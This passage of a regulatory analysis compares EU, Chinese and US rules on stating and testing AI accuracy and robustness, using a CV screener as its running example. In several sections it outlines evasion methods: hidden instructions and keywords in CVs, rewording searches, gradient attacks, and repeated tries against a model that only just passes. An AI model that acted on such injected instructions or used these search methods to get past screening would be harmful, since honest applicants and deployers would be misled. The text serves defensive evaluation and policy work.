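International standards are not automatically a substitute. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible basis for the Act's quality-management duty but rejected it, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act.

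For now, the provider of the CV screener must defend its own choice of methods. It can cite a draft standard as evidence of what specialists consider good practice, but the text may change before publication.

The checklist the Commission uses to review finished standards gives some idea of what the Commission will accept. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance objectively. These criteria are hard to meet for robustness, because the available methods usually let the provider choose both the test and the pass mark.

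### Robust "under any circumstances", up to a threshold

The most detailed public text on measuring robustness is ISO/IEC 24029-3, an international draft dated 8 December 2025. It covers statistical methods and is the third part of a series on neural networks. The draft calls a system robust if it performs as well as usual "under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2025).

No finite test could establish that, and the draft's procedure requires much less. The organisation describes the system's *domain*, meaning the inputs it is supposed to handle. It then lists the changes the system should withstand and sets a threshold for each test. If the result is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust along that property". The organisation must justify its thresholds by the task, the use and existing good practice, but the draft gives no numerical values and doesn't require anyone else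 to approve the thresholds.

There is a reasonable case for letting providers choose their own robustness thresholds, since no single number could suit both a tumour detector and a CV screener, and fixing the threshold before the test fits Article 9(8). But two providers with different thresholds could test identical screeners, get identical results and reach opposite conclusions about whether their product is robust.

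The draft's main methods differ in what they count.

**Performance drop.** The tester subtracts performance under unexpected conditions from performance under expected ones. If the unexpected condition is that half of all unsuitable applicants copy phrases from the job advertisement, the screener's accuracy falls from 97% to about 92.7%, a drop of 4.3 points. With a threshold of 5 points, the screener counts as robust, although its false-pass rate has risen from 2% to more than 10%.

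The draft does at least treat such a change as a robustness problem, even when every input belongs to the intended domain. In one of its examples, a speech recogniser is designed for equal numbers of men and women, and its performance may change if 80% of the speakers in use are men. By the same reasoning, a rise in the share of applicants who copy phrases is a concern even if each CV looks ordinary. The organisation must also keep collecting data from actual use and check them against the original thresholds, more often for riskier systems. These checks could reveal that a trick is spreading, but only if someone checks whether the applicants who passed were suitable.

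To measure the **failure rate**, the tester alters inputs in a specified way and counts how many cause a failure. The draft suggests swapping neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, or adding random web addresses to the end of a text, and checking whether the output changes. Some tests only compare the outputs before and after the change, so nobody has to label the inputs. But in these tests, a CV that the screener wrongly passes both times counts as a success.

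The rate is an average over altered inputs, so it doesn't show whether the failures are spread over many applicants or concentrated on a few. A provider could avoid this problem by counting each applicant, with all 1,024 rewordings, as one test case that fails if any version wrongly passes, which would give the 12% worst-case figure. The draft neither requires nor forbids this method.

**Rare events.** The draft refers to methods from reliability engineering, including *multi-level splitting*, for failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Suppose the screener scores CVs from 0 to 100 and passes those with at least 90. For one rejected CV, one in ten random rewordings scores at least 75. The tester collects many rewordings that reach 75 by making small changes to those that already do, and finds that one in ten of these reaches 80. The tester repeats this for 85 and 90, with the same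 one-in-ten result each time. The chance that a random rewording passes is therefore about 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. This takes a few thousand runs, while 4,000 random rewordings would probably include no pass.

The tester then compares the estimate with a critical probability set in advance. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the screener counts as robust for this CV, even though the tester has found a version of the CV that passes. An applicant who could see the score might find one in much the same way.

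ISO/IEC acknowledge that these statistical approaches are "not sound". In this field, a method is sound if a property always holds when the method reports that it does. A statistical test can sample from anywhere in the input space and can find real failures, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

The draft describes two further methods. One estimates the smallest change that would alter a decision, and the other examines the geometry of the network's outputs. Under the draft, organisations should use them to compare models and not "in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness", so neither method's result would be suitable as a declared level on its own.

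### Two sentences on measuring attacks

The draft's two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness suggests computing the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation". It names several ways to create the altered inputs, including projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient once and changes every input value by the full permitted amount. It also names a method from mechanistic interpretability, a field that normally tries to explain how networks work inside.

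Both sentences use "can", which in a standard marks a possibility, not a requirement or even a recommendation. The clause doesn't mention adaptive attacks, the number of tries or what the attacker knows. A provider could run only the fast gradient method and report the result, although weak attacks have repeatedly made image models look far more robust than they were.

The clause is of little use for the CV screener because there is no obvious limit on how much an applicant may rewrite. ISO and IEC could reply that the document covers statistical methods and that attacks belong in a security standard. That division makes sense only if the security standard covers people who search for failing inputs by rewriting what they submit.

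### Proof in ISO/IEC 24029-2

Part 2 of the series, published in 2023, has a stricter test. In the draft, ISO/IEC (2022) explain that statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it requires formal analysis, which ends in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

A *stability criterion* for a classifier is met only if a decision holds for every input in a domain, so finding no failures in a test on 10,000 CVs would not be enough. This worst-case requirement usually has a narrow scope. ISO/IEC distinguish local properties, which concern the surroundings of one test input, from global ones, which hold for all possible inputs. A local property might be that a network still recognises a particular photograph of a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, and proving this guarantees nothing about other photographs.

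The draft also explains why proof is harder for CVs than for images. There are at most 256³ⁿ different 8-bit colour images with n pixels, which is a huge but finite number, while the number of valid English sentences is infinite. The draft recommends limiting whatever may vary, for example by setting a maximum sentence length, but the set would still have to be much smaller for the provider to check every version.

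The ten pairs of phrases are such a set. Checking every version proves the 88% figure for the unsuitable applicants in the test, but the figure is only an estimate for other applicants.

### What prEN 18282 reveals about its attackers

CEN and CENELEC sell the full text of the draft cybersecurity standard. The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction and some of the definitions.

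Its table of contents comes closer to describing an attacker than either ISO/IEC document does. The headings under adversarial testing cover identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and "Attacker knowledge assumptions". Other headings cover red-team testing, in which people imitate attackers, acceptance criteria, and the instructions for use. A provider that described the attacker, tested against it and put the result in the instructions would produce a figure much like the specimen for the CV screener.

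The headings don't show whether the standard or the provider specifies what the attacker knows. Common Criteria sets its attacker levels centrally, which makes ratings easier to compare. The headings also don't show whether the acceptance criteria include numbers, and none of them mentions the number of tries, the time available or the attacker's skill, although the clauses beneath them may.

In the introduction, CEN and CENELEC state that the standard "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks" and that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. Nolte and colleagues similarly think that Article 15 doesn't require complete protection. A provider therefore could not honestly present compliance with the standard as proof that no applicant will get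 a bad CV through.

The sample doesn't make clear who counts as an attacker. Its introduction uses the Act's phrase "unauthorized third parties" and adds that the level of protection should take foreseeable misuse into account. Its definition of cybersecurity refers instead to "malicious third parties", which fits a dishonest applicant more easily.

### Does a rewritten CV count as an adversarial example?

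The AI Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model fail, without limiting how much they may differ from ordinary inputs. In prEN 18282, an adversarial example is an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour.

Suppose an unsuitable applicant rewrites every sentence of a rejected CV, keeps the facts the same, and passes the screening. The system's behaviour is different and unwanted, but whether the change to the CV is small depends on whether one measures the words changed, which gives a very large change, or the meaning, which gives one close to zero. The definition also compares the input with "a typical or expected input", not with the applicant's earlier version. A well-written CV may look entirely typical and so hardly contain a perturbation at all.

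The definition probably comes from research on images, where "small" has an agreed measure. It is wider than the Act's description in one respect, because it doesn't require that anyone intended the failure, so a smudge on a scanned CV could meet it.

The draft has other terms that suit the rewritten CV better. *Model evasion* is an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. The draft also defines indirect prompt injection, which would include instructions hidden in a CV. The table applies these terms to four tricks, assuming that each turns a correct rejection into a wrong pass and that the applicant counts as an attacker.

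| Change to the CV | Adversarial example | Model evasion | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to a language model | Probably, because it adds only a line | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden keywords | Probably, if there are few | Yes | No |
| Phrases copied from the advertisement | Depends on how much the applicant copies | Yes | No |
| Complete rewrite with the same facts | Only if "small" refers to meaning | Yes | No |

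The assumption that the applicant is an attacker matters because the draft defines an attack partly as an attempt to "make unauthorized use of an asset". An applicant who used the normal form could again argue that the employer had authorised this.

If the applicant does count, the draft covers the complete rewrite as model evasion. It has one set of measures for "Adversarial attacks or model evasion", but its heading for the tests is only "Adversarial testing". A provider that took this to mean small changes might test only the ten pairs of phrases and report 12%, whereas in the specimen declaration, testers who could rewrite the whole CV got 38% of applicants through within fifty tries. CEN and CENELEC could prevent that reading by replacing "small" with a requirement that the correct answer stays the same.

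### Which kind of figure each document produces

| Document | What the provider measures | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, performance drop | Performance on ordinary and changed data | Average-case |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, failure rate | Share of altered inputs that fail | Average-case, unless each test case covers every allowed version |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, rare events | Chance that a random change causes a failure | Average-case |
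| ISO/IEC 24029-3, adversarial clause | Errors under attack within a fixed limit | Estimate of the worst case, too favourable if the attack is weak |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Whether a property holds throughout a domain | Worst-case |
| CEN and CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Results of tests with stated attacker knowledge | Attacker-relative, judging by the headings |

Providers who follow the accuracy documents, prEN 18281 and ISO/IEC 4213, get average-case figures. The table omits the new Parts 4 and 5 of prEN 18229 because they have no published text yet.

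Neither ISO/IEC 24029-3 nor the public pages of prEN 18282 call for measuring how often users find a failing input within a stated number of attempts. A provider could report 97% accuracy, a small performance drop and a good result on slightly changed inputs, all measured correctly, and the employer would still not know how often an applicant gets through within fifty tries.

### General or sector-specific standards

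Tamponi and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that general standards will always leave such gaps, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. The answers to "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" depend on the use, the data and the model. They propose general standards that set shared terms and principles. Under these, more specific standards would identify the risks and suitable tests in each field. A repository to which providers could add new methods would help keep the tests current.

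For recruitment, a specific standard could require providers to measure the false-pass rate when applicants use copied phrases, hide text or apply repeatedly. It could also fix the number of tries so that employers could compare products. This would partly meet the Commission's demand for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices. ISO/IEC 24029-3 indirectly supports the argument for specific standards, as it says the relevant changes depend too much on the use for anyone to list them all in advance.

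General standards have practical advantages, though. JTC 21 is already late with a few of them, and a separate standard for every use in Annex III would need many more experts. Standards for smaller fields might take years. A company that sells one language model for hiring, lending and education would have to follow several documents that might define the same metric differently. General standards also give authorities a common vocabulary for comparing evidence.

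Sectors aren't an ideal way to divide up the problem of search either. A tumour detector in a hospital and the same detector at an insurer both belong to health care, but only the insurer's version has users who gain by fooling it. The CV screener and a bank's credit chatbot both face people who retry, though they belong to different sectors. A general standard could instead apply wherever users can search for failing inputs and gain from finding them, and require the provider to report how often they succeed within stated numbers of attempts. Specific standards could then supply the numbers and the list of input changes.

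The standards bodies already divide some of their work by type of data. The draft prEN 18281 covers images, and Portail Qualité lists an ISO/IEC project on the accuracy of systems that process natural language. A standard from that project may suit a system that screens CVs better than one written for images.

### Who writes the standards

The decision whether to keep "small" in the definition of an adversarial example is partly technical, but it also determines how much testing companies must do and how well the definition protects honest applicants. The public can see little of how JTC 21 makes such decisions. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* recorded concerns that outsiders had no access to the agendas and minutes of the committee and its working groups, or to its membership. The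 committee's code of conduct also bars participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent, unless official minutes already do.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained in July 2025 that a few large technology companies dominated the process. The European Commission replied that it held no official statistics, but cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. It added that writing such standards requires industry expertise. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), organisations for consumers, trade unions and small businesses were among about 200 registered participants at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. These headcounts don't settle the dispute, because a company that can pay someone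 to attend every meeting may have more influence than several volunteers.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished and approved harmonised standards. It didn't decide whether the same applies to minutes or lists of participants. The Commission holds that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also points out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. But by then the main choices are already in the text, and commenters can't see which alternatives the committee rejected or why.

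The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the process and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to work more openly, and suggested ways to do so. The Commission may soon have stronger means, because it has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012, as *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reported in October.

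## How Chinese and American rules treat stated accuracy

The European drafts mostly let the provider set the pass mark. China's rules for generative AI require at least 90% of a model's test answers to be free of listed problems. In the United States, medical devices often need review before sale, but a company can sell most other AI products at any level of accuracy as long as it doesn't mislead buyers.

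A duty to reach an accuracy figure and a duty not to mislead people about accuracy can give opposite results. If a chatbot answers 85% of test questions acceptably, a developer who advertises 85% and can prove it has misled nobody but falls short of the Chinese threshold. Another developer could meet the threshold with a chatbot that reaches 91%, yet deceive its customers by advertising 99%.

### China's question banks and pass marks

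Chinese rules from 2023 require some providers of generative AI to assess their services and file the results with the authorities. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out how to do this in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes this document as the benchmark for the security assessment in Article 17 of the 2023 rules. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The new standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so it would not cover a CV screener that only passes or rejects applicants.

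The provider first writes banks of test questions. The main bank must cover 31 risks, from inciting subversion and ethnic discrimination to copyright infringement and leaks of personal data. Of two smaller banks, one contains questions the model should refuse and the other contains questions it should answer. The assessor then draws questions at random from each bank.

| Test in GB/T 45654-2025 | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
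|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Content of answers, judged by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses every question. Its questions must cover subjects that a cautious model might avoid, such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

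The 2024 document has the same bank sizes and rates, but it splits the software test into one with keywords and one with classifiers. The provider can carry out the assessment itself, but senior managers must then sign the report. A provider that misses a requirement despite taking measures can report this and explain how it plans to comply. The report's conclusion is then that the service partially meets the requirements.

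The 90% mark is in the main text of the 2025 standard, while the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for Reference". A standards seller's catalogue also lists the whole standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, as "recommended". It probably matters more in practice than that word suggests, because its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated both documents, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

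### What a 90% pass rate can hide

The pass rate is an average over questions the provider has written. The minimum numbers for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, so a provider with a bank of 2,000 can choose the topics of the other 870 freely. It could write most of them about risks its model handles well.

The standard also doesn't set a separate pass rate for each risk. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to all 50 questions on terrorism, all 50 on ethnic hatred and all 50 on violence and obscenity, but answers everything else well. That is 150 bad answers in a bank of 2,000, or 7.5%. A random sample of 1,000 questions would include about 75 of them, and the standard allows 100. The model would almost certainly pass, although anyone who asked about those three subjects would get a bad answer every time. Biometric testers avoid this problem by reporting each type of fake separately.

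The standard also doesn't require a confidence interval. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the 95% interval for the acceptance rate on similar questions runs from about 88% to 92%. If a model refuses 285 of 300 questions, the interval for its refusal rate runs from about 92% to 97%. A model whose true rate is slightly below either threshold therefore has a fair chance of passing.

A larger worry is that the provider knows the questions. The standard suggests improving models with a bank of risky questions and then retesting them. It doesn't expressly forbid training on the assessment questions, whereas the international specification TS 4213 bars developers from tuning a model on its test set. The State Administration for Market Regulation does call for updating the banks at least monthly, which limits the problem if the new questions really differ from the old ones.

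### Repeated tries against a model that just passes

Neither Chinese document sets a quota for adversarial prompts. The banks are organised by the topic of the answer, not by how the user asks. A provider may include jailbreaks, but it can meet every stated minimum using only direct questions.

Suppose a model only just passes, so that 10% of its answers to the main bank are bad and it fails to refuse 5% of the questions it should refuse. If every try is independent and has the same chance, the attempts formula gives these results:

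| Tries | At least one bad answer (10% per try) | At least one failure to refuse (5% per try) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% |

Someone who draws seven questions at random from the bank has a better than even chance of getting at least one bad answer. As with the CV screener, repeating one question may be much less effective than drawing new ones, while rewriting it after each refusal or copying a question that has already worked may be much more effective.

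The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output. Users may find it harder to get a bad answer from the service, because a filter may block the answer before they see it. Neither document sets a pass rate for the filtered service.

Other parts of the rules cover users who keep trying. Under the 2024 document, the provider must take measures such as suspending the service when a user enters illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. In the example, five tries would give a 41% chance of a bad answer, and if the user could make five more on each of the next nine days, the chance would reach 99.5%. The 2025 standard replaces the fixed numbers with a limit that the provider sets and must announce to users. Only inputs that the provider's software recognises as bad count towards these limits, so they are less effective against a user who disguises the request.

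The 2025 standard also requires providers to monitor inputs for injection and adversarial attacks. To assess this, the evaluator checks that the provider has a detection system and keeps logs, but doesn't have to attack the model or measure how often attacks succeed.

The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in both titles, can mean safety or security. CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because they judged the documents to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. Their reading fits the tests, which measure bad answers to a fixed list of questions, while monitoring is meant to deal with attackers.

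### What the FDA asks makers of medical devices to report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Its main guidance on reporting the performance of AI devices is the draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency wants to finish the guidance during the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA marks the draft as non-binding and "Not for implementation", although some of the laws it explains are binding.

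The draft recommends that the maker of a tumour detector tell its users:

- where the test data came from, how many cases there were, and how experts established the correct diagnosis
- the performance figures, such as sensitivity (the same measure as recall) and specificity, with a confidence interval for every estimate
- how performance varies with patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, the severity of the disease, the hospital and the make of scanner
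- any known limitations, such as a rare form of the disease that hardly appeared in the training data

This is much more detailed than Article 13 of the AI Act, which doesn't mention confidence intervals. The draft also covers most of what a buyer needs to know before relying on an average-case figure. Under the draft, makers should test on independent data that represent the intended patients, hide the test data from the developers, and explain any difference between the tested version and the one on sale. If a doctor makes the final decision, the main test may have to compare doctors who use the device with doctors who don't, because the model's accuracy alone doesn't show how well doctor and device work together.

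The FDA sets no general minimum accuracy. The maker sets the criteria for success before the study and justifies them on clinical grounds, and the agency then decides whether the evidence is good enough. For many devices, the maker has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which then serves as the standard in place of a fixed number. This takes more work than applying a 90% rule, but it suits devices better because the acceptable miss rate is different for tumours than for sprained ankles.

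The draft recommends testing robustness against reasonably foreseeable changes in the inputs and conditions of use, where the risk justifies it. It covers deliberate attacks separately, under cybersecurity, and lists model evasion as one of the threats. That category would fit the dishonest clinic that edits scans until an insurer's tumour detector confirms a disease, if the clinic counts as an attacker.

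The maker should explain how its security tests address such risks. The tests should include at least *fuzz testing*, which feeds malformed data to the software to see whether it crashes or misbehaves, and *penetration testing*, in which people try to break into the system. But an altered scan can be a perfectly valid image file, and the clinic needn't break into anything to submit it. A device could therefore pass both tests and still give the clinic the wrong diagnosis it wants on the tenth try. The draft recommends adversarial training and input checks against evasion, and says makers should explain any resulting loss of accuracy. It doesn't call for figures on robust accuracy or on attackers' success within a stated number of attempts.

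The draft does list "changes in users' behavior" among the possible causes of declining performance that a maker's monitoring plan may track. Such a plan could catch the clinic's edited scans after the device is sold, but for many devices the FDA doesn't generally require one in the application.

Generative AI makes it harder to describe a test population, because a device that accepts free-text questions can receive almost anything. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the paper's central idea as a "competency-based approach". The paper contains 26 questions for the public, on topics including risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring. It is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), so any requirement to measure repeated attempts would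 have to come later.

### When an advertised figure lacks support

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. Under this law, a company needs adequate evidence for an objective claim about its product when it makes the claim. The FTC can therefore challenge an unsupported accuracy figure without determining a more accurate one.

**IntelliVision** sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems. It advertised that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had no racial or gender bias, and was trained on millions of faces. It also said its anti-spoofing technology ensured that nobody could trick the system with a photo or video. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people and then made variants of those images. According to Mondaq's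 *Face Value AI and Facial Recognition Technology Claims Draw FTC Scrutiny*, the software fell outside the top 100 in tests by the US standards institute NIST, and its error rates differed between demographic groups.

For the spoofing claim, by contrast, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate support, so the agency didn't have to prove that a photo had ever fooled the software. The claim would have been hard to support in any case, because it was a worst-case claim about every photo and video, and a test can cover only some of them. Even if 300 printed photographs had all failed to fool the system, someone with 50 independent tries could still have about a 39% chance of getting in.

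The FTC's order against IntelliVision, made final in January 2025, bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance for different groups of people, or its ability to detect spoofing (Hunton, *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*). Claims that the software is unbiased need "competent and reliable testing" (Bloomberg Government, *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims*, 2024), and the company must document its tests (Mondaq). The order lasts 20 years (Faegre Drinker, *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*), and each violation may cost up to $51,744. None of the terms described in these sources sets a maximum error rate or specifies which spoofs a tester must try.

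**Workado** sold a tool for detecting text written by AI and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool to classify only academic writing, and that it was right just 53% of the time on general text. The 98% figure therefore failed even as a claim about average accuracy, because the company applied it to a kind of text for which it had no evidence. The FTC's order, final since August 2025, requires competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about how well the product works, but doesn't prescribe a test set.

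The FTC did not need to consider users who test a detector repeatedly until it fails, although this is easy to do with a text detector. A student can paste in an AI-written essay, see the result, change a few sentences and try again. Even if the detector had been right about 98% of ordinary essays, a teacher could not have told from that figure how many rewrites it would take to avoid detection.

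Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement that the AI has made up. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a penalty. By the rule of three, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support such a rate. It would also need to define "severe" clearly, because a narrower definition lowers the rate without improving the software.

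Under the Texas settlement, when Pieces advertises such a measure, it must explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check its claims. A hospital could then see what Pieces tested and what it counted as a failure. The settlement doesn't specify an attacker, which is reasonable here because hospital staff don't gain from a false summary.

In another case from 2025, the FTC alleged that accessiBe had falsely advertised that its AI tool could make any website meet the accepted guidelines for access by disabled people. This was a worst-case claim, because a single website that still broke the guidelines after using the tool would disprove it. The company agreed to pay $1 million and may not repeat the claim without evidence.

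In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The order concerned what customers might do with the tool rather than a figure Rytr had advertised, so setting it aside doesn't show that the FTC has stopped policing accuracy claims.

### Who sets the mark, and who chooses the questions

| Rules | Who sets the threshold? | Who picks the test inputs? | Do they consider a searching user? |
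|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 | The standard | The provider, within quotas for each topic | In monitoring and suspensions, but not in the pass rate |
| FDA draft guidance | The maker, subject to FDA review | The maker, to represent the intended patients | As a security threat, with no measured success rate |
| FTC and Texas cases | Nobody, but the company must be able to support its own claim | The company, though the authority can point to other tests | Only if the claim is about resisting such a user |
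| EU AI Act | The provider, if the level is "appropriate" | The provider | Probably, but the wording is disputed |

A fixed pass mark like China's makes it easy to see who has failed, and a company can't avoid it by not stating its accuracy. But two models that both score 90% are comparable only if their question banks are equally hard, and each provider writes its own. The Chinese standard could fix this by requiring an outside body to keep a secret question bank that includes prompts that have made other models fail.

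Users may also never see the result. The Chinese standard requires a provider to publish the service's limitations and a summary of the models it uses, but not its pass rate, so users can't tell a service that scored 90% from one that scored 99.9%.

American advertising law, by contrast, applies to the figures a company publishes, and a company that publishes none has much less to defend. A cautious seller may therefore prefer vague praise to a precise number. Article 13 of the AI Act removes that option for high-risk systems by requiring the provider to state a level, but the provider can still choose an easy test. It would help to add the Texas requirement that a company explain how it calculated its figure, because an employer could then see that the CV screener's 97% came from applicants who each sent one CV.

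An American seller could probably defend "97% accurate" for that screener if it stated clearly that the figure came from such applicants. If the seller also claimed that applicants can't game the system, it would be making the same kind of claim as IntelliVision, and would need results from people who had seriously tried to game it.

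## What follows when someone finds a failing input after release

Suppose the provider starts selling the CV screener in January 2028 and declares a false-pass rate of 2%. In March an applicant posts a paragraph on a job forum, and any CV that contains it gets through. Whether the declared figure is now wrong depends on what kind of figure it is.

### What the paragraph does to each kind of figure

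The 2% is the average-case false-pass rate for unsuitable applicants like those in the test. It still holds on the day of the post, because applicants are sending the same CVs as before. It becomes a bad forecast as people start to use the paragraph. If 10% of unsuitable applicants paste it in and the rest behave as before, the false-pass rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100%, or 11.8%.

The table shows the effect on an employer with 10,000 applicants, of whom 200 are suitable, if the suitable ones don't use the paragraph.

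| Unsuitable applicants who use the paragraph | False-pass rate | Unsuitable applicants passed | Share of passed applicants who are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 196 | 49.5% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 292 | 39.7% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 1,156 | 14.2% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 4,998 | 3.7% |

Article 13 requires the provider to state the level that "can be expected". A provider that has read the forum can no longer expect 2%, even though it could still truthfully write that the rate was 2% in its test.

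A published failing input can immediately disprove a worst-case figure, even if nobody ever copies it. Suppose the provider had relied on an attack test to declare that, for 88% of unsuitable applicants, no added paragraph of up to 100 words leads to a pass. The post shows that the true share is zero. The narrower 88% figure for the ten pairs of phrases still holds, because the paragraph isn't among the listed changes. If a listed rewording did lead to a pass for an applicant whom the provider had counted as safe, either the provider made a mistake in its check or the employer is running a different version.

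How a failing paragraph bears on an attacker-relative figure depends on who found it and how. The specimen declaration gives a 38% chance of success within fifty tries for an applicant with a chatbot and no inside knowledge. If a former employee of the provider who had a copy of the model found the paragraph, the discovery doesn't affect that figure. If an ordinary applicant found it after thirty tries, the success is consistent with the 38%, though it would disprove a claim that such applicants never succeed.

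Publishing a failing input on a forum matters more than discovering it, because every reader can then make the system fail on the first try. The specimen's figures lapse at that point under its own terms, so the provider would have to withdraw them and test again.

### Monitoring and correction by the provider

The provider's first duty starts before anyone finds a failure. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or "other sources", which could include the forum. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

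Recruiters can tell the provider much of what it needs to know about false passes, because they see everyone the screener lets through. In the table, the share of passed applicants who are suitable falls by about ten percentage points when only 1% of unsuitable applicants use the paragraph. An unusually weak group of applicants could cause a similar fall, but then the same paragraph wouldn't keep appearing in their CVs. Wrong rejections are harder to track, and unless the employer rechecks a sample of rejected CVs, the provider can't tell whether the declared accuracy of 97% still holds.

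Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has "reason to consider" that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. A single failing input needn't trigger this duty, since Article 15 doesn't require complete protection. But if a published paragraph makes the screener fail for anyone who uses it, the provider has good reason to doubt both the screener's resilience and the expected level stated in the instructions.

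The provider's own 3% limit is a useful warning threshold, although the Act requires it only for tests before sale. A provider that chose that limit would struggle to explain why it did nothing about a rate of 11.8%. Sending employers the new rate would correct the instructions, but the screener would remain just as easy to fool.

If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. Whether the screener presents such a risk depends mainly on what happens to the honest applicants whom the false passes displace.

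### When a failure becomes a serious incident

A provider must report a *serious incident* to the authorities. This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

The declared level can affect what counts as a malfunction. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a system as malfunctioning if it falls short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation, even under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A rise from 2% to 11.8% would fit that description. But a malfunction is reportable only if it leads to one of the listed harms, and the draft counts only significant, large-scale breaches of fundamental rights, such as a recruitment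 system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. Several hundred undeserved interviews would not normally qualify.

A hasty repair might come much closer to the Commission's example. Suppose the paragraph had spread mainly through an advice site for recent immigrants, and the provider responded by rejecting every CV that contained it. The screener would then turn away many suitable recent immigrants.

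*Article 73*, as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives the provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people across several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

Before informing the authorities, the provider must also not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later study of the causes. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include software updates and changes to log files, but Article 20 requires immediate correction. The provider can meet both requirements by saving the faulty version and its logs, sending a short initial report, and then repairing the system. The guidance is apparently still a draft, although the Act required the Commission to issue it by August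 2025.

### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. An employer whose recruiters keep seeing the same paragraph should therefore tell the provider. But if the instructions give only an average and don't mention repeat applications, the employer has little reason to look for them.

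If the employer has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. If a serious incident occurs, the employer must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours.

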